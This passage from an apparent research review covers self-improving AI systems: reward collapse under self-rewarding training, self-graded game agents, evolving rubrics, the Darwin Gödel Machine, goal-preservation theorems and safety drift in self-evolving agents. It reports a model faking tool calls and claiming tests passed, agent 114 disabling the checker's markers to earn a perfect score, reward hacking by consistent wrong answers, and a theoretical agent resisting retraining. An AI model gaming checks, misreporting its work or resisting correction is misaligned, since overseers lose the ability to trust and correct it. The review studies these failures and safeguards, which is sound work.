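Accuracy stops at 70% in this example but collapsed on DAPO, because a model can also learn a shortcut that works across questions. If it always gives the same final answer, every vote is unanimous and every reward is 1, even though it does no mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that harder problems encourage this shortcut because learning to agree is easier than solving them. A large collection also keeps supplying new questions on which the shortcut earns reward. On a test set of only 30 problems, the model settled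 on an answer to each one, the reward stopped providing any signal, and accuracy stayed high.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theoretical defense of self-rewarding, including guarantees for repeated training. In one of its procedures, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. In the example above, the wrong answer would get −0.69 and the right one −0.92, so the wrong one would again get the higher reward. A reward like this contains no information about the question beyond the model's own probabilities. It can make good use of what the model already knows, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than it gives the right answer.

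### How common the collapse is

Later work suggests that the DAPO result was not a fluke. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting and "self-certainty", which rewards a model for being confident, on several models and subjects. Under prolonged training, every model failed in some way except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it stayed stable only with majority voting. With self-certainty, it collapsed after about 200 steps. Its stability under majority voting fits the example above, since a specialised model should have more questions on which the right answer is its most common one at the start.

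A collapse can also be hard to notice. In experiments described in *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained on majority votes learned to put a wrong but consistent answer in the box for the final result, while the reasoning before it stayed largely orderly. Their scores on programming and general-knowledge tests hardly changed. A developer who skimmed the reasoning, or who tested the model only outside mathematics, might not realise that anything had gone wrong. (Whether learning to hack a reward changes a model's behaviour more broadly is a separate question.)

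A doubled score is weaker evidence of new mathematical ability than it appears. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority votes can replace verification, and describes the question as unsettled. It cites evidence that some gains in this field came from rewards that had little to do with correctness, or from models that had already seen the test problems. Reinforcement learning may also mostly strengthen abilities a model already has.

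### Remedies for the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, and all of them helped.

Early stopping uses a small set of questions with known answers to find the training step where accuracy peaks. Holding back 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. The reward is still flawed, but people can use this method to see when to stop relying on it.

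To make frozen labels, the researchers recorded the original model's majority answers once and used them throughout training. This was much more stable than updating the votes and worked about as well. A model that gives the same answer to everything no longer earns full reward, because the stored answers differ from question to question. But the labels still contain the original model's mistakes, so the model would keep learning the wrong answer on the 30 bad questions in the example.

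The remaining remedy is to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The researchers chose these either by how often the original model got them right, which requires true answers, or by how large the majority was, which doesn't. Both versions prevented reward hacking throughout three passes over the data and performed nearly as well as training on all of DAPO with true answers. Choosing by the size of the majority assumes that the model is rarely both confident and wrong. That may be reasonable for competition mathematics, but less so for subjects where misconceptions are common in the training text.

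Early stopping and frozen labels both rely on something training cannot alter, either known answers or an older copy of the model. Only the known answers can reveal that the model was wrong from the start. Without an outside measure like this, the problem can go unnoticed. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the scores used to accept a system's updates rose while an external measure of correctness fell.

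### SIMA 2: tasks and grades from other models

Google DeepMind has tried using separate models to set and grade tasks. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini, Google's main family of language models, that plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Clune is a member of the team.

To learn a new game, the agent works with two other Gemini models. One watches the game and sets tasks that seem achievable from the current position. The other watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. People wrote the grading instructions and adjusted them until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired examples.

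The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. They began with a fixed list of tasks chosen by people, such as "Extinguish the campfire". At first the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of self-training, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than experienced human players'.

The grades come from the same Gemini model that supplied the reward, so they can't separate skill at the game from skill at satisfying the grader. The fact that the agent beat experienced players doesn't resolve this. The grading instructions also reward directness, so a person who takes a slightly indirect route to some berries could lose points to an agent that is no better at the game. The team had more independent tools, since it used programs that read on-screen text to test the agent in ASKA before self-training.

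In another experiment, Gemini both chose and graded the tasks. Researchers then instructed the trained agent by hand to work through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence in which players unlock tools and buildings. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence than a grader's scores because the game determines whether a shelter exists, however generous the grader is.

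People kept some control over the tasks in this experiment by telling the task setter to concentrate on skills that matter for progress, such as crafting and building. The task setter also received the grader's results and assigned more practice where the agent was weak. Practising weak skills is sensible, but this arrangement lets grading errors affect the choice of tasks. If the grader failed to recognise a finished fence, for instance, the agent might spend hours building fences.

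The team then used a model, Genie 3, to generate the virtual world as well. The agent trained in city scenes and improved on nearly all its training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not trained, which is early evidence that the skills transfer. But a generated world has no technology tree, so it is harder to measure success without relying on a model's grading.

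### Rubrics that models write and revise

The instructions for SIMA 2's grader are a rubric, a set of criteria for scoring an attempt. Researchers now use rubrics to train language models on tasks with no single right answer, such as giving health advice. A grader checks an answer against each criterion, and the results become the reward. A language model often writes the rubric too.

A rubric is much easier to read than a neural reward model, but a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model being trained improves. Suppose a rubric for advice on a minor burn rewards answers that recommend cool running water. Once every answer does, they all get the same mark on that criterion, and it no longer provides a training signal. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) calls this saturation. The model can also learn to exploit criteria that never change, for example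 by mentioning cool water in answers about frostbite.

Several projects from 2026 train the rubric writer alongside the model being graded. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does this because fixed rubrics can't adapt as the model's answers change. It is hard to decide what makes a new criterion good. Rewarding criteria that separate the answers prevents saturation, but a criterion such as "contains a semicolon" might separate them very well without measuring quality, so the training also needs some way to tie the criteria to quality.

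The projects differ most in what they use to anchor the reward. In the self-evolving rubrics project, the model writes criteria for its own reasoning and is rewarded according to the share that are valid. A criterion counts as valid if meeting it correlates with reaching the known correct answer. If the model writes five criteria and three are valid, its reward is 0.6. Known answers are a strong anchor, but this method works only where someone already has them.

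*EvoRubrics* (2026) rewards its generator for criteria that distinguish good answers from bad, and for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance, to keep it from drifting towards arbitrary criteria. The paper also describes a fully self-supervised version without the prepared rubrics. The generator's reward still favours varied criteria that separate the answers, but no longer depends on comparing them with a human standard. Since the prepared rubrics are meant to prevent drift, this version should need the closest monitoring.

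*EvoRubric* (2026) has one model write both the answers and new criteria for grading them. A set of basic criteria, the grader and a "meta-verifier" stay fixed, so the model can add criteria but can't remove the basic ones. This is a useful protection, but it covers only what the basic criteria mention, and a new criterion could still change the answers in unwanted ways.

*RubricArmor* (2026) also points out that revising a rubric during training addresses only behaviour that the model has already produced, so a loophole may stay open until the model finds it. RubricArmor instead simulates cheating and repairs the rubric before training starts. This also lets people inspect a finished rubric, which is easier than inspecting criteria that change during training. But the simulated cheating has to be at least as inventive as the model's own, and the model may become more inventive as it learns.

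### What an independent checker leaves open

An outside checker works best in formal mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe in *Alignment via Generalization* that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound program checks the proof, the reward and the goal are the same. They regard this as exceptional. Ordinary code can pass every test and still contain a bug that appears on some other input.

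Absolute Zero's deduction puzzles are close to the mathematical case, because the correct output is by definition what Python returns. Its induction puzzles are more like ordinary code, since a program can match every input-output pair in the test and still differ from the original program on other inputs.

For goals that no single test captures, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend writing many specific requirements, training on some and checking the model on others. With their simplest method, measuring the gap between the two groups to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples, though they also give a method that needs fewer examples. The gap is an average of squared violations, on a scale where the largest possible violation is 1. The result applies to a model that has finished training, so one that keeps training on its own tasks would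 need fresh checks later. The result also covers only the kinds of requirement that people thought to include.

Accurate marking also does not determine which tasks are worth learning. Absolute Zero excludes programs that involve chance, dates or reading files, partly because their answers are harder to check. The model can therefore set itself any number of puzzles without practising much of what programmers do.

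People can partly correct for this by testing the trained model on benchmarks they chose themselves. Zhao and colleagues learned this way that the puzzles had taught the model some mathematics. People can also read a sample of the tasks, which neither the solver's score nor the proposer's reward can replace. Running the code in Python would verify an answer to a puzzle about bypassing a login check just as accurately as an answer to one about sorting a list, and the solver would earn the same point for either.

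## A coding agent that rewrites itself against a fixed test

Absolute Zero's model kept writing new puzzles, while the program that checked its answers stayed the same. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the tasks also stay the same, and the agent changes. The system starts with a simple programming agent, which edits its own code to produce new versions. An automatic test measures how well each version solves a fixed set of programming problems.

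*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. The Gödel machine would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the change was beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for practical AI systems. An extra tool for searching code, for instance, might help one language model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* therefore replaces proof with testing. Testing is far more practical, but a good result shows only that the new version did better on the tasks in the test.

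### How the system makes a new agent

Each agent is a language model plus the code around it, often called a scaffold, which contains the agent's instructions and tools and sets the order in which it works. The starting agent had two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Starting from this agent, the system repeats four operations.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
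2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement, much like a feature request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing its own code, which produces a new agent, its child.
4. The child attempts tasks from the benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

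The choice of parent depends on an agent's score, which is the share of tasks it solves, and on how many working children it already has:

> weight = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + working children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents. With three invented agents, the calculation looks like this:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
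|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 × 0.2 = 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 × 1 = 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 × 1 = 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system has already built on it four times, so it is more likely to build on B next. It could also choose C, because a weak agent may contain an idea that becomes useful several edits later. This follows Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones.

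Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python software projects, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50. It goes on to a further 140 only if it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two. Even so, one run on this benchmark took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

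### What stayed outside the agent's reach

An agent could rewrite its whole scaffold, but it could not change the underlying language model, the benchmark, the way the archive works or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could edit the search process or even retrain the model, but they left both for future work, largely because of the cost.

Restricting the changes to the scaffold makes mistakes easier to undo, because researchers can go back to the earlier file. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that changes to a scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model.

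In the two-level formula, F is the benchmark score, which stays fixed. The closest thing to a generated objective is o1's request, which specifies what the parent should work on. A bad request does limited damage to the search because the child is scored on the same benchmark whatever the request.

In older systems, people sometimes did the job of F. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard unproductive rules. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nobody approves individual edits before the system tests them. People influence the search mainly through their choice of benchmark.

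### What the search achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which newer models have long surpassed, so the comparisons matter more than the scores.

The Polyglot figures cover the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose more, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some gap is normal, because a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck. The SWE-bench figures come from tasks that guided the search, so the improvement on new tasks may be smaller than 30 percentage points.

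Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the agent to get better at editing agents. Self-improvement added the other 11 points, which is substantial but smaller than the headline gain of 30.

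The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak baseline for judging open-ended search. It can't return to an earlier agent, so one bad edit makes every later improvement harder. A version that always builds on the best agent so far avoids that problem and is a fairer comparison. The full system beat it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, which suggests that building on weaker agents helped produce better ones. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents.

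In these comparisons, each version had the same number of iterations but not the same budget. On SWE-bench, the versions without self-improvement and without an archive cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full system. Zhang and colleagues checked how repeatable the full system's results were on Polyglot, which is much cheaper to run. Three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

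### Did the agents learn the test?

The coding agent never saw the benchmark's private tests while solving a task, but o1 saw them when it diagnosed a failure. Information about the right answers could therefore have reached the agent's code through o1's requests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

In transfer tests, the improvements also carried over to a benchmark that the agent had not evolved on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

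The best SWE-bench agent also outperformed the starting agent with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, it solved 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. This makes sense because the improvements the search had found don't depend on knowing the answers. The agent could now view part of a file, replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best.

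The Polyglot agent transferred less well. Zhang and colleagues say the improvements generalise across models, but on Polyglot they barely do. The agent had evolved with o3-mini, and when the researchers switched it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%.

The experiment is good evidence for open-ended search under a fixed outer objective. It doesn't show what happens when a system chooses its own objectives, because people wrote the benchmarks and the experiment used the same kind of score throughout to identify which agents looked promising.

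### A perfect score without a fix

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a reliability problem using the system. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without running the tool. In one case, it reported that a set of software tests had all passed when it had run none of them.

They scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point for showing no invented tool use, and a second if it also used real tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average, so two points on two tasks and one on the third would give 1.67 out of 2.

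To detect invented tool use, the researchers used special markers that the agent's code added to the record whenever a tool really ran. A model imitating a tool call tended to copy the markers too, so the checker counted a call as invented if they appeared in the model's own text.

Over 150 iterations, the search found two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the record of tool use and tried ways to stop invented calls, such as deleting them from the output. Zhang and colleagues judged that the agent had reduced the problem somewhat without gaming the score.

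Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had stopped adding the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the checker found nothing. Selection by score alone would favor this agent over the one that had made real progress.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. They say this kind of gaming happened more often when agents could see the code, so hiding it helped but didn't stop the gaming. The checker was also fixed, but it depended on evidence from code the agent could edit, much as GenProg's test depended on answer files that a candidate repair could delete.

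It's hard to say whether the agent was trying to cheat. The edit replaced the markers with a more structured record of the same tool calls, and its comments describe this as a change of format. It may have been an ordinary tidy-up that happened to disable the checker. The search would reward the edit either way, because selection depends on the score, not the reason for an edit.

### What the lineage record contributed

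Nobody could have told from the perfect score that anything was wrong. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' code as well as their scores, and their evidence against agent 114 is the edit that removed the markers.

The archive made this edit easy to trace. It links each agent's code changes to the parent that made them, so a reviewer can follow any agent's ancestry back to the start. Agent 114 was only two edits from the starting agent, so there was little to read. If the flaw had turned up in a much later agent, the record would also have shown where it entered and which other agents had inherited it. Researchers could then have discarded that branch and continued from an earlier agent.

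But a record of changes doesn't identify the harmful ones. Someone reading the edit without knowing how the checker worked could easily have approved it as a tidier format. The reviewer needed to know about the markers and be suspicious of a perfect score reached so quickly. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code increasingly complex and hard to interpret, which would make even a complete record less useful.

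The other safeguards limited what a bad agent could do. The agents worked in isolated environments with limited network access and strict time limits, and the researchers did not deploy any of them in real software projects. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They say they are confident that the work was never unsafe, but that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

### A part that the system cannot modify

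Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same kind of search could make agents safer or more transparent if the evaluation rewarded those properties. They also consider building written principles into an agent from the start, but it is hard to ensure that the agent keeps them, because an agent that can rewrite its instructions can also delete the principles.

One option they mention, in a single parenthetical remark, is an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. They don't describe or test a design for it.

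The Darwin Gödel Machine already had some of this, because agents couldn't edit the benchmark or the rule for choosing parents. It had no automatic way to stop a run when an agent gamed its score. Adding one would not have been enough to catch agent 114, because a fixed component that looked for the same markers would have found none and let the agent continue. The component would have needed its own evidence, such as a log of every tool call, recorded as it happens by software outside the agent.

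The component would also need a suitable standard. If it only counted solved programming tasks, it would not halt an agent that solved them with insecure code. Zhang and colleagues warn that a benchmark that omits safety or robustness could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

### Does a better programmer improve itself better?

Zhang and colleagues state that their design depends on the assumption that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing an agent is a programming job. The assumption would also explain why the full system did better than the version in which the starting agent made every edit.

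The share of new agents that could still edit code is harder to interpret. It was 51.3% in the full system, but 32.5% both when the starting agent made all the edits and when agents edited themselves without an archive. The advantage appeared only when agents edited themselves and the system could also choose among earlier ones.

A high-scoring agent can also have disappointing descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that estimates an agent's potential from the performance of its descendants. Suppose agent X solves 45% of tasks and its descendants average 40%, while agent Y solves 35% and its descendants average 48%. Before either has children, the Darwin Gödel Machine is about twice as likely to choose X. A system that selects agents by their descendants' performance would come to favor Y.

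The assumption has a more basic limit for safety, because it concerns only how well an agent can change itself, not whether people would want the changes. An agent that programs better may also be better at finding edits that raise a flawed score.

### What later systems made editable

The assumption is much less plausible outside programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure editable too, including the instructions, memory and tools that an agent uses to change itself.

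The researchers still fixed the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model and the number of iterations, partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments. In a small trial, they let agents edit this rule, starting from random choice. The average test score was 0.491 with the edited rule, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the human-written rule. The differences were not statistically significant, but the trial gave no sign that keeping the rule under human control reduced performance.

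The paper's safety discussion consists of precautions and warnings rather than experiments. Agents ran in isolated environments without general internet access, and the researchers kept the final test tasks from them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that withholding those tasks prevents agents from learning the final test directly but doesn't stop them from gaming the tasks that guide the search. They also warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that current safeguards may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

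One result looks more encouraging. An agent learning to predict which research papers a conference would accept began predicting acceptance for 99% of them. The system had developed its own check for lopsided predictions, and after a correction its accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. This self-monitoring is useful, but the search favoured fixing this fault because it lowered the score, whereas Agent 114's fault raised it. Hyperagents can also pass on unsafe behaviour, as in Pu and colleagues' example of the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks.

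Some newer designs let the system edit more. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use two agents to improve software that learns to solve optimisation problems. One agent edits the software, and the other can edit the first agent and itself. The software project includes the problem set and the evaluation protocol, and the paper treats all the project's files as editable. Unless something outside the project protects the test, an agent could raise its score by choosing easier problems.

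## Whether an agent's values hold while it retrains itself

An agent that can edit its own test may also be able to edit its goals. In a well-known argument from 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions are still working towards them. Similarly, someone who badly wants to finish a novel has a reason to refuse a pill that would make them lose interest in writing.

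If this argument held for real systems, people would only have to get an agent's goals right once.

### Three agents at a chessboard

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a theorem, but the theorem depends on how the agent judges the future. The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. The agent's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, rewards winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces this function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

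Whether the agent uses the command depends on which scores it adds up. Suppose it averages 0.6 per move while trying to win, and would average 0.1 by the original function if it stopped trying. Each move counts for 10% less than the one before (a discount factor, γ, of 0.9), so a steady score of x per move is worth x ÷ (1 − γ), or 10x, in total.

| Agent | How it judges a change of goal | Value if it keeps the goal | Value if it replaces the goal |
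|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its play won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, correctly predicting how its play will change | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between replacing its goal and keeping it, so it may replace the goal by accident and perform badly from then on. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions according to the original utility function.

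*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had also offered an earlier proof that an agent would not choose to change its utility function. But the proof assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain, and under that assumption even the ignorant agent looks safe.

An agent that keeps its goal can still behave badly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out a chess-playing agent that keeps its original utility function but tampers with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

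### Small mistakes that grow

The theorem also requires an agent that always picks the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this requirement. If each choice can fall short of the best one by up to ε, they show that the worst-case loss at step t, up to a constant factor, is

> min(ε ÷ γ^(t−1), 1 ÷ (1 − γ))

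With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.01 at the first step, 0.07 at step 20 and 1.75 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, the maximum possible loss.

The loss can grow like this because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, a loss of 1.75 that begins at step 50 counts for only 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of that size might therefore accept a modification that does serious damage later.

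Imperfect knowledge is less of a problem in this model. An agent that optimises perfectly with a slightly wrong utility function loses some value, but the loss does not grow as it modifies itself. These are worst-case results, and the model leaves out human correction. Even so, every practical AI system optimises imperfectly, so the original theorem offers it no guarantee.

### When the agent does not choose the change

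In both papers, the agent decides whether to modify itself. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude changes made by somebody else, but training is usually a change of that kind. When Absolute Zero's solver gives an answer that Python accepts, the training procedure adjusts the network to make similar answers more likely, whether or not the model would have chosen that change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the benchmark score helps determine which agents have descendants. An agent that protected its goals in ways that lowered its score would probably have fewer descendants.

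An agent could still influence its training indirectly, by working out which behaviour would leave its goals intact and behaving that way. A realistic agent would have a reason to try this, but the theorem doesn't show that it would succeed.

Agents that edit their own instructions come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, because they choose their changes. But they would also need to foresee the consequences, which they often failed to do in the experiments described below. An agent that writes a rule to finish today's task without considering the rule's later effects is more like the ignorant agent than the realistic one.

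Everitt and colleagues point out that successful goal protection becomes a problem if the original utility function is wrong, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix it. In the vacuum cleaner example, retraining robot B with a penalty for broken vases would reduce the dirt it removes from 95 grams to 90. That is a loss under its present goal, so a realistic robot B has a reason to prevent the retraining. They add that an agent designed to learn its goals gradually may have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Goal stability is therefore desirable only if people are confident in the goal, or if the agent's goals include accepting correction.

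### Lost safety training

Researchers use "drift" for several different changes. A model can lose its safety training or acquire new goals, or its instructions or memory can change while its weights stay the same. The difference matters because people can delete a bad instruction from a file but can't isolate and delete a bad behavior in a network's weights.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of measurements. It examines self-training, accumulated memory, tools that agents create or download, and automatic changes to a workflow, the sequence of steps an agent system follows to do its job. In three cases, the study used the same 160 requests for malicious code, which makes the results easier to compare. "Attack success" is the share of requests for which the system produced the requested code.

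| What changed | System | Refusals before | Refusals after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero, 7B coding model | 31.3% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Model | Absolute Zero, 14B coding model | 32.5% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

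Only the Absolute Zero rows involve a change to the model's weights. After practising on programming puzzles it had written itself, the smaller model refused one of the 160 requests, down from about 50. On a broader set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell in all four Absolute Zero models, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

Shao and colleagues found a similar change in SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising the things it recently failed at. Before self-training, it refused to edit a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it began the edit. Its rate of completing unsafe actions across the whole benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

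These results show that safe behaviour can weaken during self-training, but they don't show that the self-generated tasks were responsible. Testing that would require training another copy of each model for just as long on puzzles written by people. Two of the four Absolute Zero models were "base" models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so they probably had less safety training to lose.

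Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), however, report in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning maintained or improved the safety of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five collections of harmful prompts. The models trained on human-made mathematics and coding tasks with answers that a program can check.

Their explanation starts from a common form of training that rewards success but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. For a given prompt, the best policy under this rule changes the share of each way of answering as follows:

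> new share ∝ old share × exp(success rate ÷ β)

A larger β pulls the model more strongly towards the original. Suppose somebody asks for a program that deletes old files. Half the time the model writes a careful version that asks for confirmation, and half the time it writes a careless version that deletes immediately. If both versions pass the tests 70% of the time, their shares stay at 50% each. But if the careful version passes 60% of the time and the careless one 80%, the careful version's share falls to 12% with β = 0.1, and only to 45% with β = 1.

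Under this formula, training preserves safety if success on the task is unrelated to it. If the two are related, keeping the model close to the original limits the loss of safety. But the formula treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to answer mathematics questions can change how it responds to a request for malware.

A program could also check Absolute Zero's answers, but the project's models still became less safe. A verifiable reward is not enough by itself to keep a model safe. The two projects used different tasks and training settings, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

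Shao and colleagues tried to repair the damage with a short round of safety training. In one 7B model, the share of safe responses had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the safety training raised it to 62.75%. This recovered most of the loss, but the next round of self-training could undo the improvement.

Small losses could also add up over many rounds. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would leave a system about 40% less compliant after 50 generations. This figure assumes a constant rate of loss and has not been measured. At that rate, a reviewer who checked only for drops of more than 2% since the last update would approve all 50, which is a good reason to compare each new version with the original as well as with the version just before it.

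### Changed instructions and memories

SE-Agent, in the memory row of the table, began refusing fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. It had spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies that worked. When Shao and colleagues gave it those summaries along with the harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Adding a note that told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate only to 66.9%.

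A later experiment gives a clearer idea of the cause. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories collected only from harmless tasks, and attack success rose in all seven. With a memory that kept growing as the agent worked, GPT-4o's rate on harmful web-browsing tasks rose from 37% to 51%. To check whether the longer prompt alone could explain the increase, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%.

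This control also helps identify the kind of drift. GPT-4o behaved much as it had before once the memories were removed, so it had not lost its safety training. The memories contained many examples of how to complete tasks but little about when to stop.

Some of the apparent decline in safety was an increase in competence. The researchers inspected household tasks where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously been harmless because it couldn't produce a valid command. Adding memories of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

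AFlow's workflow looked equally harmless. The system had learned to generate three solutions and have a model combine them into one answer, which is a sensible way to write ordinary code. But when the request was for malware, the combining step tended to select the most complete solution. In one case, it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated this by printing a message.

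Shao and colleagues' experiments on tools are weaker evidence of drift. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. But the experiments used only 25 cases, each built around a known type of security flaw, and had no earlier version of the agent for comparison. They therefore can't show whether the agents became less safe or wrote insecure code from the start. Saving insecure code as a tool does make the mistake last longer.

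*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between agents that can edit themselves and agents that cannot. The researchers gave personal-assistant agents access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and other records. One agent in each pair could edit its instructions, memory procedures or tools while doing ordinary tasks. The researchers then froze it and tested it on new tasks. The other agent, which could not edit itself, took the same tests.

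The self-editing agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the paired agents. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the paired agents never did. The researchers searched for tests that the paired agents passed and the self-editing agents failed, which makes the zero less impressive. For the same reason, the figures can't show how often unsafe behavior would occur in normal use.

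A better comparison includes all 3,435 attempts from the search, even those left out of the final tests. The self-editing agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the paired agents 833 times (24%). In 242 cases only the paired agent failed, so self-editing sometimes made an agent safer. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the agents, since the search kept revising tasks to expose it.

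Individual edits can be reasonable and still cause trouble later. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if its user switched that option on. Other agents turned a shortcut that suited one task into a rule for "all future" tasks, and that rule then overrode an older safety instruction.

Das and colleagues caught many of these failures in one model by monitoring the agent's written reasoning. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It was much less effective for tools, where it stopped only about 55%, because an agent can reason sensibly about using a tool without noticing a flaw in the tool itself.

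### The OpenClaw report

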